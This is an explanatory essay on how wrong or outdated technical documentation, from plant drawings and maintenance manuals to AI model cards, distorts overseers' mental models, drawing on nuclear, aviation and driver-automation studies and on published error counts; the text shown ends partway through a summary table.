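# How inaccurate documentation affects human oversight of complex technical systems

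## What overseers read, and how documents come to be wrong

Technical documentation consists of the drawings, manuals, records and written descriptions that people use to understand a system they cannot see in full. Overseers depend on it most. An overseer is anyone who must understand a system well enough to direct, approve, correct or stop it, including operators, maintainers, engineers, inspectors, regulators and the evaluators who test AI models.

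Overseers often work from a drawing of the equipment instead of inspecting it directly. *Equipment found live*, a safety notice from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), describes an ordinary case. During an outage, staff had locked off electrical supplies so that people could work safely. A foreman then tested an oil pump motor's heaters, which should have been dead, and found them live. The drawing and the breaker schedule (the list of which breaker feeds what) both showed the heaters on the wrong circuit. Nobody was hurt, and IMCA explains that the mistake had gone unnoticed because the work was infrequent. The two documents agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the error, and it took a test of the equipment to find it.

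The drawing had given its readers a false mental model, or working belief about how the system is arranged and how it will respond. A documentation error is any statement, drawing or omission in a document that would lead a competent reader to such a belief.

### What each kind of document shows

A piping and instrument drawing shows how the pumps, valves, instruments and controllers of a fluid system are connected, and an electrical schematic shows the connections between relays, fuses and motors. Most of these drawings are not to scale. According to *Engineering Symbology, Prints, and Drawings* (1993), a Department of Energy training handbook for US nuclear facilities, two items side by side on a piping drawing may be in different buildings; the drawing gives only their order in the system. A reader who infers their locations from it has misread a correct document. A logic diagram reduces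 a control circuit to its conditions, so that an engineer can work out how a valve responds to a signal without following every relay contact.

Each drawing also has a revision block, which lists the number, date and subject of every reissue, starting from revision zero. An overseer can use it to tell how old the drawing is, but not whether someone has since changed the plant without updating the drawing.

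An as-built drawing is meant to show a system as it was actually built rather than as it was planned. The Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016), a standard for the department's nuclear facilities, applies the term only to documents that someone has verified by physical inspection and confirmed to be consistent with the design requirements. The words "as-built" in a title block do not prove that anyone did either, or show when. The standard uses a separate term, "as-found", for marked-up documents on which an inspector has recorded the actual arrangement and how it differs from the approved documents.

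Operating and maintenance manuals describe what actions to take and how the system should respond, such as which pressure should fall when a valve is opened. They also determine the state of the plant after a job. *Configuration management in nuclear power plants* (2003), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), requires procedures that return circuits and equipment strictly to their operating configuration after maintenance. A system's configuration is the actual arrangement of its parts, connections and settings at a given time. If a manual omits one valve from the closing checklist, workers who follow it can leave the plant in a configuration that no drawing shows.

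Asset records identify parts. The Department of Energy standard describes a database that links each component to its design requirements, the reasons for them and the associated documents. An engineer may order a spare after consulting the record, without ever seeing the part.

A safety report sets out what an operator has promised a regulator. At US Department of Energy nuclear facilities, this report is the documented safety analysis, which describes the conditions, safe boundaries and hazard controls that form the basis for safe operation. The department relies on this analysis when it authorises a facility to run. If the analysis describes a pump that the operator has removed, the department's authorisation rests partly on equipment the facility no longer has.

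In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages that a developer publishes with an AI model. The card names the developer, date and version, lists intended and out-of-scope uses, describes the model's training and limits, and gives test results broken down by group and condition. The version entry serves part of the purpose of a revision block, since it lets a reader match a known fault to the right model. Mitchell and colleagues were less demanding about training data, and accepted that developers might be unable to disclose it.

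"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Such models only return a label or a score, which may be why the paper's suggested sections don't cover what a model is connected to or can act on. That omission is harmless for a smile detector, but an overseer badly needs this information for a model that runs commands on a computer.

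Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, call model cards the primary documentation framework for AI models and point out that the reader is often another developer, who builds the model into a larger product. They compared ten published cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics. All ten explained the quality of the data, process or results, but none explained security measures against outside threats. The sample is small, but earlier researchers had singled out half of the cards for praise, so the omission is not limited to careless authors.

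A system card is a long report in which an AI developer describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at release. Much of it describes what happened in an evaluation environment, which consists of the computers, network and instructions that testers use to run the model. Some system cards also discuss the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering or acting. Unlike a plant inspector, who can examine the pipes, an outside reader can usually inspect very little of this directly.

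### Three things that must agree

Configuration management is the work of keeping design requirements, documents and the actual system in agreement. The Department of Energy and the IAEA both base their guidance on these three elements. The IAEA says that the plant should conform to its documents, the documents should accurately reflect both the plant and the requirements, and a change to the requirements should carry through to the documents and the plant.

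Suppose a design requires a relief valve that opens at no more than 10 bar.

| Requirement | Drawing | Installed valve | What has parted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bar or less | 10 bar | 8 bar | Drawing and system, though each meets the requirement |
| 10 bar or less | 12 bar | 10 bar | Drawing and requirement; the valve itself is acceptable |
| 10 bar or less | 10 bar | 12 bar | System and requirement; the drawing looks acceptable |
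| Lowered to 9 bar | 10 bar | 10 bar | Requirement and both of the others |

A regulator who compares the drawing with the requirement will object to the 12-bar drawing, even though the valve is fine, and will approve the 12-bar valve, which could let the vessel burst. Desk review cannot tell a safe plant from a dangerous one when the drawing is wrong. In the last row, the requirement has changed but the valve and the drawing have not. The IAEA warns that when safety standards change, staff cannot update every affected document at once, and some documents are never updated.

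Real plants differ from their documents in the same ways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1985 notice *Discrepancies Between As-built Construction Drawings and Equipment Installations* describes both equipment that was installed incorrectly despite correct drawings and deficient drawings of correct hardware. The right repair depends on whether the drawing or the installation is wrong, but a maintainer who trusts the drawing is misled in either case.

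A discrepancy is any recorded mismatch between a document and the system, whether or not it matters for safety. A wrong wire tag and a missing valve both count. A documentation error can sit in a drawing for years, and it counts as a discrepancy only once someone has found and recorded it.

### Five kinds of error

Documents mislead their readers in five main ways.

1. **Wrong from the start.** A designer hands over files that no one corrected to match the installation as it stood at commissioning, a risk that the IAEA notes.
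2. **Outdated by a change.** A maintainer cannot get an identical spare and fits a different part, while the parts list and the maintenance procedure still describe the old one.
3. **Silent about something.** Workers discover electrical circuits that do not appear on the as-built drawings, as the Department of Energy (2020) reported in a review of electrical events.
4. **Ambiguous.** An instruction to leave a cabinet door open gives no reason, so a worker cannot tell a safety measure from a passing convenience, and shuts it. The cabinet is the IAEA's own example.
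5. **Correct, but not in the hands of the person who needs it.** Builders install a pipe support to a superseded drawing because the change papers refer to the old revision, which happened at one site in the NRC notice.

The last of these is strictly a failure of distribution, since the right drawing exists. The builder ends up with the same false belief.

According to the IAEA, one reason outdated documents are hard to prevent is that people tend to correct only the documents they need for the job in front of them. An engineer who adds a water pipe needs the piping drawing, but not the study of what would happen if a pipe burst and flooded the room, even though her new pipe has made that study wrong. Management of change is the procedure by which an organisation reviews and approves a modification and enters it in every affected document, but it is difficult to update them all. Some changes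 never go through the procedure because nobody decided on them. For example, wear alters the gap between a machine and its supports, and the maintenance instructions keep the old figure.

Documentation can also become less complete as the people responsible for it change. At handover from designer to owner, calculations and justifications can go missing, and with them the reason for a feature, which the IAEA calls "know-why". Staff keep private notes and databases that nobody controls, and when they retire or change jobs, whatever they never wrote down is lost. Errors also go unnoticed when something is rarely used, as happened with IMCA's heaters, so a lack of complaints about a document may only mean that nobody has used it.

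### Connection and control

An error about connection misstates what is joined to what, such as which pipe feeds a tank, which cable supplies a heater, or which networks a test computer can reach. An error about control misstates what acts on what, such as which switch stops a pump, or whether an AI model can send an email or only draft one. The Department of Energy's *ORPS Operating Experience Report* (2007), a digest of incident reports, includes a clear example of a control error, in which a mislabelled breaker led a subcontractor to energise an unconnected power line.

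The two are easy to confuse because one sheet often shows both. The Department of Energy's *Engineering Fluid Diagrams and Prints*, a module of its drawing handbook, says that a main purpose of a piping and instrument drawing is to show how the instruments interface with the equipment. One sort of error can also cause the other. IMCA's drawing showed the heaters on the wrong circuit, so a reader would have opened the wrong breaker.

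Some safety engineers draw control in a separate diagram. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method, the main diagram is a control structure. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) puts the human operator at the top, automated controllers below, and the turbine or pump at the bottom. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish this diagram from an architectural model or a physical diagram. They also show the loop it describes, in which a controller holds a model of the process, acts on the process through actuators, and receives feedback through sensors. A human controller's model is a mental model. A false statement about control can lead the overseer to send the wrong command and then misread the response.

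The distinction matters because different checks catch different errors. A walkdown is a physical inspection that compares the installed system with its drawings, item by item. It is good at finding an extra pipe, but it will not show that a controller closes a valve that it should open according to the manual. An overseer needs a functional check to find that error, which means operating a part and observing whether it behaves as documented. A functional check may in turn miss a stray connection that carries nothing during the test.

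### Why a wrong document can be worse than none

If IMCA's breaker schedule had had a blank beside the heaters, whoever planned the isolation would have seen the gap and had a reason to trace the cable. Instead, the schedule had an entry that presumably looked like all the others, and nobody had a reason to check it.

Suppose a reader who finds a gap in a document spends *c* hours checking the system, while a reader who finds an entry trusts it. If the entry has a chance *q* of being false, and acting on a false entry does harm equivalent to losing *h* hours, then trusting it does an average harm of *q* × *h*. The entry is worse than a blank whenever *q* × *h* is greater than *c*. If tracing a cable takes one hour and an electrocution is equivalent to losing 10,000 hours, an unchecked entry does net harm once more than one in 10,000 is false. These figures are invented, and real harms are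 hard to convert into hours, but they show how accurate a document must be before it is safe to rely on it alone for dangerous work.

The argument assumes that people check when they see a gap and otherwise believe what they read. Experimenters can test this by giving people false descriptions. The argument also requires the gap to be visible. When a circuit is missing from an otherwise complete drawing, it looks like there is no circuit there, so the omission misleads readers as a false statement would.

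A single wrong entry can be worse than a missing one, but that is no reason to throw all the drawings away. An overseer without drawings would have to trace the whole system, which isn't feasible, and would end up guessing. A drawing that is mostly right at least shows where to look. An author who is unsure of an entry about the heaters, for example, can mark it "not verified" so that the next reader knows to test them.

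## How a wrong description shapes what people believe and do

A false entry in a document does harm only through a reader. She believes it, expects the system to behave accordingly, and that expectation affects how she interprets the instruments before she acts. Years can pass between reading and acting, but in the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, all of this happened during a single descent.

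In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes a case in which a pilot asked for clearance to fly an approach that uses a radio beacon named Rozo. The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter R. In the flight management system, the aircraft's navigation computer, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the pilot needed to type "ROZO" in full to select the right one. The pilot typed R, and the aircraft turned towards mountains.

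The pilot had apparently assumed that R, the chart's code for Rozo, also meant Rozo in the computer's database, and so expected the aircraft to head there. The display gave no warning that the first R on its list was not the nearest beacon with that identifier. Jeppesen-Sanderson supplied both the chart and the database but had not told airlines how they differed. A reviewer who checked only the chart would have had no reason to object to it.

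Leveson tells the story partly to warn investigators against stopping at one explanation and missing the others. She lists seven explanations for the typed letter that all fit the events, including the crew's haste, the computer's design, the airline's training and the lack of an international naming standard. The mismatch between chart and computer was one cause of the crash, and a better display might have exposed it in time.

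### Acting on a model of the system

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) explains these steps through the control loop behind STPA, in which a controller acts on a process according to its model of that process. A thermostat's model may contain only the current temperature, the target and a rule or two about heating. A human operator's mental model is far larger but must contain the same kinds of information: how the variables affect one another, the current state of the process, and how that state can change.

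Instruments keep operators informed of a system's present state. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship to leave in the mistaken belief that its doors were closed, and an indicator on the bridge could have corrected him. Operators learn how the parts of a system relate mostly from manuals and drawings, which show, for example, which valve feeds which tank and what happens when it opens. No gauge displays those relationships. An operator who has learned them wrongly will use them to interpret every gauge, and may find a plausible explanation for a reading that should have alarmed her.

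Leveson names four errors that can occur when a controller's model of a process differs from the process itself. The controller may give an unsafe command, as the Cali pilot did; fail to give a necessary one; give the right one too early or too late; or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

An omission from a list can keep people from taking a necessary action. F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone had instructions to switch to a different radio mode for a list of aircraft types that could not interpret their jam-resistant broadcasts. Black Hawk helicopters also lacked the new radio equipment, but the list left them out. The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters, and this contributed to a friendly fire accident.

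Timing errors can come from documents that are right on average. A designer works with a valve's average closing time, while real valves vary around it. If a manual gives ten seconds and the installed valve takes fifteen, an operator who waits ten seconds may start a pump while the valve is still moving. (The seconds are invented; the variation is Leveson's example.)

Automatic controllers can also act on wrong information. A typing error in a data tape used to steer a Titan/Centaur rocket led to the loss of the rocket and the Milstar satellite aboard. The tape was in effect part of the software's model of the process. Nobody was testing the software with the real tape, because each developer thought someone else was doing it.

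Operators can misunderstand a plant even when they read its documentation correctly. Leveson distinguishes the designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system. The designer forms a model before construction, and the organisation bases its training and work instructions on that model. The actual plant differs from it and keeps changing, so the instructions are always somewhat out of date. Operators correct their own models by using the system and watching how it responds, which sometimes means crossing a limit to find out where it is.

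### How a false belief makes an alarm look normal

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows that expectations can change how people interpret an alarm. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop had to warm it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed would not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Scientists had proved this for the original catalyst, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Operators and designers therefore thought a runaway reaction was impossible.

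During the warming, alarms sounded and the pressure fluctuated, but the operators considered both normal for a start-up. They also thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. Their work instructions omitted the flow of nitrogen because nobody considered it critical. The operators had written those instructions themselves, without the experience needed for the job, and no safety engineer had reviewed them.

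The documents were only part of the problem. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect its hot spots, and the control room did not display how fast the temperature was rising. An operator with a correct description of the catalyst would still have had poor instruments, but she would have known that a runaway reaction was possible and would have had a reason to stop and investigate when the pressure rose.

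Accounts like this are limited because investigators reconstruct beliefs after the event and cannot rerun the start-up with correct instructions to see whether the operators would have stopped. Experimenters can do something close to this by giving similar people different descriptions of the same system.

### Three descriptions of one cruise control

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, then at Chemnitz University of Technology, published the most direct test in 2013. Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, covers the same experiment. The experiment used adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

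Fifty-one novice users of cruise control formed three matched groups of 17. The first group read a correct description of the system, the second read an idealised one that left out the problems the drivers would meet, and the third read an overcritical one that added problems that never occurred. Every driver then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. The cruise control was identical for all, so any difference between the groups came from the description or from chance.

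Beggiato measured each driver's mental model with a questionnaire about what the system could and could not do, and also asked about trust and acceptance. He measured attention indirectly by giving drivers a visual side task throughout, reasoning that a driver who expects trouble will do less of it. This measures caution rather than knowledge, but it doesn't require drivers to report on their own alertness.

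| Description | Mental model | Trust and acceptance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The profile towards which the other groups moved | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back the side task when difficult situations were developing |
| Idealised | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily, without recovery | Drivers cut back only after meeting a problem for the first time |
| Overcritical | Moved towards the correct group's as the false problems faded | Started lower, then rose steadily | Caution about the false problems had already declined by the second drive |

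The drivers in the second group read the idealised description, which gave no sign that anything was missing, and kept working on the side task as the first difficult situation approached. They seem to have taken the absence of a warning to mean that there was nothing to watch for, instead of treating it as a gap to investigate. The correctly informed drivers were ready for the same situations.

Experience then taught the second group much of what a better description would have. After meeting the problems, they were more careful in similar situations on later drives. This is encouraging for a function that people use often and where one mistake does little harm. In the simulator, the first encounter with a problem only reduced trust somewhat, but on a real gas network it may be an accident.

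The false warnings in the third group did little lasting damage to trust. Beggiato concludes that describing too many problems is better than concealing some, and that more information is better in the long run. Three drives by 17 people are weak evidence for that advice, and a car has far fewer functions than a refinery. An operator whose manual contains hundreds of needless warnings may stop reading them, and this experiment could not have detected that.

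### True warnings fade too

The third group's beliefs faded because the problems did not exist. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), a road study, shows that correct information can fade too. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove a car equipped with the system along the same route ten times within two months.

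Learning, trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, in which gains are large at first and then shrink. All three levelled off after five drives, a total of about 185 km or three and a half hours of driving.

However, system limits that the drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues therefore recommend reminding users of such limits from time to time, for instance through a tutoring system in the car.

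The study does not establish the reason. A driver may forget what she read two months ago, or she may conclude from ten uneventful drives that the limit is not real. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison group that read the manual but did not drive. The distinction matters because a reminder may help a driver who forgot, but it may not persuade one whose experience seems to contradict the manual.

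Better preparation does seem to help. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies* tested 78 licensed drivers in a full-size driving simulator at the University of Iowa, 39 with a strong mental model of adaptive cruise control and 39 with a weak one. A later study from the foundation, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology*, used strong and weak groups as benchmarks and supports a link between the accuracy of the mental model and driving performance. In the first study, researchers sorted drivers by a screening questionnaire instead of at random. Drivers who knew more may already have been better or more careful drivers, so the comparison is weaker evidence about descriptions than Beggiato's.

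### When a stated accuracy differs from what people see

A model card may give an AI model's accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples that the developer kept out of training. A user may find that the model does better or worse in her own work. When *Misplaced Trust* (2020) appeared, no experiment had conclusively shown whether such performance information helps people use a model well, or which people it helps.

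Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much weight people give to a model's stated accuracy. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, a worker read about the two people, guessed whether one would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change the guess. Some workers had no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

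These figures came from four models the researchers had built, which scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out participants. The researchers chose 40 dates for which all four models gave identical predictions, so every worker saw the same advice. After 20 dates, each worker learned her own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

People who had read a higher figure changed their guesses to match the model more often and said they trusted it more. The effect shrank once they had seen the 80% score, but did not disappear. Paying a ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

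Twenty predictions are too small a sample to put this lingering effect down to stubbornness. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right in about 13% of such samples, so a worker who had read 90% and then saw 80% had no strong reason to reject the stated figure. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the chance is under 2%, so a worker who had read 95% had more reason to doubt it.

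Yin and colleagues then varied the score that workers saw. When the model got everything right, its stated accuracy still affected trust. When it was right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy had at most a very small effect afterwards. Largely disregarding the stated figure in that case is roughly what a sensible reader would do, since a model with 90% accuracy would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right in less than one in ten thousand samples. In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the stated accuracy.

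*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same speed-dating task but added a confidence score to each prediction. The scores changed how likely people thought the model was to be correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed its predictions. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected whether they followed it. Once people had seen the model at work, observed accuracy had more influence than stated accuracy, and Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people relied on it too heavily given the small number of trials. If so, people who happen to see a model succeed on a few easy cases could trust it despite an accurate warning in its model card.

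The mere presence of a number may also raise trust. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to separate deceptive texts from genuine ones with a model's help. They trusted the model more when they saw a statement of its accuracy, even if the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance when the two answers are equally common. Expressing the figure as a frequency almost removed the effect. But in a later deception study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), the combination of guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. The claim that any number raises trust therefore needs more support before it guides the design of model cards.

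All of these participants were laypeople working on tasks with little at stake, and the models only chose between two labels. The workers in Yin's experiments also saw a screen showing how often the model had been right, which many users don't have. A user who never learns the outcomes of her decisions cannot correct the stated accuracy figure.

### Functions that people rarely use

Each prediction that someone checks is a small test of a model's stated accuracy, but ordinary use leaves many other statements in technical documents untested. A person can use an AI model for a year to summarise reports without learning whether it could also send an email. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down function were designed for unusual conditions, so crews could learn little about them from routine work.

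This suggests that experience corrects a wrong description only for the functions people use. Errors about rare states would then go uncorrected until an emergency. If a state arises independently with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance that someone has not met it after *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a state that arises once in a thousand drives, a driver has a 99% chance of not meeting it in ten drives and a 61% chance of not meeting it in 500. By then she is experienced, and everyone, including her, may assume she knows the system.

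Leveson's account implies that operators can keep a false belief about a system when they receive no feedback that would correct it. At Shell's Moerdijk site, the false belief about the catalyst concerned a start-up, which the operators had not been trained to carry out and would have had little chance to practice during ordinary production. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites, but knowledge of them did not correct the belief at Moerdijk.

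In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared regular users of the system with non-users, 26 drivers in all. Each drove a simulator once with the system and once without it, and each time came upon a stationary vehicle in the lane. The risk of collision was higher with the system for both groups. Among regular users, the safety margin was closely related to their mental model of what the system would do in that situation, but trust had no detectable influence on how they drove. This is a reason to give more weight to Beggiato's results on attention than to his results on trust.

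The AAA Foundation's study of new owners offers similar but weaker evidence. After six months with their cars, drivers knew somewhat more about adaptive cruise control and did better than a group with only nominal training, but they still fell between the strong and weak benchmarks in both knowledge and driving.

The road study calls for a change to the rule, however, because disuse did not simply preserve beliefs. The 15 drivers tended to forget the limits that they had read about but never encountered. In the simulator, belief in false warnings about problems that never arose also faded. Long disuse seems to move people towards believing that nothing unusual will happen, whatever the document told them. Forgetting a false warning may be harmless, but people may also forget a true warning before they need it, and nothing contradicts a false reassurance.

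The most important conclusion for safety is still an inference. Drivers in Beggiato's simulator soon met the problems that the idealised description left out, so they could correct their beliefs. None of these experiments falsely reassured people about a function, let them work for months without using it, and then created an emergency in which they needed it. Researchers could do this in a training simulator, and the result would be more useful than another questionnaire about trust.

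Beggiato's findings from a simulated motorway may also apply less well to a control room. The drivers were novices who worked alone and from memory. A plant operator has colleagues and formal training, and can practise rare events in a simulator. She can also open a written procedure during an event, so she may still see a warning she has forgotten. These differences should make her less vulnerable than a driver to forgetting correct information in the manual.

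Colleagues, emergency procedures and practice protect an operator much less when the manual is wrong. Her colleagues have read the same manual, and the emergency procedure may repeat its error. Practice may not help either, because, as Leveson points out, organisations build formal training from the designer's model of the plant. Unless someone has compared a training simulator with the real equipment, it may behave exactly as the faulty documents describe. An operator can then rehearse a rare event many times, succeed every time, and become more confident in a response that will fail in the actual plant.

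## Estimating how often documents are wrong

Until someone checks a drawing or manual, an overseer needs an estimate of how often documents of that kind are wrong. Published percentages range from under 3% to over 85%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted and how thoroughly they checked.

### One set of errors, three error rates

Software offers the clearest example, because a program can count both the errors and the statements. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, searched for the names of code elements, such as functions and settings, in the documentation of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their program flagged a reference as outdated if the name was in the code when someone last edited the document but is no longer there. In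 a Google project called glog, for example, a developer renamed a setting in June 2018 and left the old name in the installation guide.

The program flagged 7,910 of 201,852 references (3.9%) as outdated. These were in 1,880 of 9,784 documents (19.2%) and 265 of 918 projects (28.9%). All three percentages describe the same errors, but the rate rises with the size of the unit because a single outdated reference makes a whole document or project count as outdated. A follow-up paper, *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023), summarised the result as more than a quarter of projects. A reader who took that figure as the chance that any one reference is outdated would overestimate it about sevenfold.

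The estimate also depends on which projects are included. The 918 projects exclude 73 whose documentation contained no reference that matched the code. Including them lowers the project rate from 28.9% to 26.7%.

The estimate also depends on the period examined. Over the full history of 800 projects, the researchers found that 82.3% of projects had contained an outdated reference at some point, and 12.3% of references had been outdated at some point. Many references only looked outdated for a while because developers occasionally deleted large numbers of files and then restored them. Opinion surveys measure how people judge the documentation as a whole. In two surveys that Tan and colleagues cite, more than two-thirds of participants believed that their system's documentation was outdated.

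### How many errors matter

A count of errors also depends on whether it includes trivial ones. The fullest count for a nuclear plant is in the 1985 notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on drawings that did not match equipment. In 1984, NRC inspectors found several discrepancies in the wiring and instruments of Fermi 2, a reactor not yet licensed to operate. Construction checks and pre-operational tests had missed them. The operator then reinspected nearly all the plant's electrical and instrumentation installations and found over 7,300 discrepancies.

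Of these discrepancies, 154 (about 2%) could have disabled a safety-related component or system or made it work incorrectly, for instance through a wiring error or a wrong part. Another 300 were faulty installations of correct designs that could have impaired safe operation, and 1,900 were deficient drawings of correct hardware. The remaining 5,000 or so were minor, such as incorrect wire tags.

That 2% reflects whether the plant would have worked, not how many of the drawings could have hurt someone who relied on them. Some of the 1,900 deficient drawings omitted installed wiring. An omitted wire may work perfectly, but an electrician who plans a job from the drawing won't know it is there. Someone overseeing maintenance should therefore treat more of these errors as serious than the NRC's grouping suggests.

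Reliable equipment is also not evidence that its drawings are accurate. In one later inspection, the NRC judged a plant's emergency diesel generators very reliable, but the generators' piping and instrument drawings were wrong about several valves.

The NRC's next large count came after trouble at the Millstone nuclear plant. The agency told its inspectors to compare selected commitments in each plant's safety report with the plant's design, procedures and practices. From late January to late April 1996, inspectors recorded 219 discrepancies in 130 inspection reports from 70 sites. In the memorandum *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements*, the NRC's executive director rated about 85% of them as minor (Taylor, 1996).

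The share of discrepancies that count as serious depends on the test used. About 15% of the 219 discrepancies were more than minor, and about 9% might require a change to the plant. When NRC specialists screened all 219 for risk, they picked out seven, or 3%. Most of the seven involved a hazard, such as a flood or a cloud of hot steam, that could disable a safety system and its backup together. Two operators may therefore have equally good documents even if one reports that 3% of its discrepancies were significant and the other reports 15%.

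Even when serious errors are rare, a single false record can leave a dangerous fault undetected. Records at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant showed that workers had braced and supported a nitrogen pipe during a refuelling stop in 1983, and that someone had inspected the work, but nobody had done the work. The unsupported pipe caused a weld to fail, and reactor coolant leaked at 20 gallons a minute through a break that could not be isolated.

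### More searching finds more errors

The 219 discrepancies come to about three per site. Taylor mentions, but leaves out of this total, several hundred minor discrepancies that one operator found when it searched its own safety report thoroughly. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 219, because the inspectors checked selected commitments during routine work and the memorandum does not give the number they checked.

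An operator's own review may miss errors. At one plant in 1997, an NRC inspector found inaccuracies in the safety report and concluded that the operator's review would not have caught them. Error counts from such reviews are best read as minimums.

Reports from US nuclear plants show how strongly the number of problems found can depend on how hard people look for them. Operators must tell the NRC when they find a design-basis issue, which roughly means that a plant is in a condition its approved design or safety analysis does not cover. Some of these issues are documentation errors, but many are not. According to the NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), operators' reports of such issues rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997.

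The plants probably did not become three times worse in two years. The increases coincided with new NRC inspections and surveys, and a jump in 1988 had also followed a new inspection programme. For 1997, operators named design errors from the time of original licensing as a contributing cause in 70% of the issues. Those errors had been present for years and were found because people had started looking for them.

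The reason for a search also affects how many errors it finds. Fermi 2's operator checked almost everything, so its count is close to complete for the installations it covers. But the operator made these checks because inspectors had already found problems, and there is no reason to think the plant was typical. The NRC also sent teams to ten construction sites between September 1982 and January 1985. Its notice describes problems at five of them, including cable supports that did not match their drawings, but gives no overall error rate.

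The only percentage in the notice from those visits comes from Nine Mile Point 2, where over 30% of design change documents resulted from errors or inadequate information in earlier changes. This figure measures how often one site had to correct its own paperwork during construction, not the share of drawings that were wrong.

*Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) explains that the content and level of detail of safety reports vary between plants, and can differ greatly between older and newer ones. This also makes the reports hard to compare, because a short, vague report has fewer statements that an inspector could find to be wrong. A low count may only mean that the report gives the overseer less information.

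### What aircraft technicians report

In aviation, the main evidence comes from technicians, who find errors in maintenance manuals as they work. *Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report* (Chaparro, Groff and colleagues, 2002), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, asked 377 technicians how often they found errors in the manuals for the aircraft they knew best. For text, 54% of the answers were "rarely" or "never", 35% were "occasionally" and 10% were "often". The share of "rarely" or "never" answers was somewhat higher for illustrations (63%) and diagrams (66%).

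These answers can't be converted into an error rate. "Rarely" may mean one page in a hundred to one technician and one in ten thousand to another, and people mainly notice errors that interfere with their work. Chaparro and colleagues say the actual rate is difficult to determine. Manufacturers were no better able to supply it, because an earlier phase of the project surveyed five of them and found no systematic attempts to track errors. The technicians were also a convenience sample, and most answers about large aircraft came from one major airline and one repair company.

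The survey is more informative about consequences. A quarter of the technicians reported adjusting or rigging a system incorrectly because of unclear or misleading procedures, and a fifth reported assembling a component incorrectly. Unclear instructions can do as much damage as false ones, but a count of false statements would omit them.

*Classification and Analysis of Errors Reported in Aircraft Maintenance Manuals* (Rogers, Hamblin and Chaparro, 2008) examined 879 requests for changes to four manufacturers' manuals. Such a request typically begins when a technician runs into a problem. On average across the manufacturers, about half of the requests were for additional information, and only 10.5% concerned incorrect information in the text. An overseer who counts only the false statements in a manual will therefore miss most of the problems its users report.

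Nobody knows how many problems those 879 requests represent. In the survey by Chaparro and colleagues, 53% of technicians said they reported manual problems only occasionally, rarely or never. The proportions of each error type may also be skewed, if technicians report some types and work around others.

Rogers and colleagues also cite an Australian survey by Hobbs and Williamson (2000) in which 67% of technicians had been misled by maintenance documentation. This is compatible with the American result, though it looks worse, because a technician misled twice in 20 years of consulting manuals could truthfully say both that she has been misled and that she rarely finds errors.

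The table sets out the main counts.

| Source | Sample and how people chose it | Unit counted | Result | Errors per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 1985 | Fermi 2, nearly all electrical and instrument installations, after inspectors found trouble | Discrepancy | Over 7,300, of which 154 threatened a safety function | Unknown |
| NRC, 1985 | Nine Mile Point 2, one of ten construction sites inspected in 1982–85 | Design change document | Over 30% resulted from errors or gaps in earlier changes | Unknown |
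| Taylor, 1996 | 70 nuclear sites, selected commitments in safety reports | Discrepancy | 219, about 85% of them minor | Unknown |
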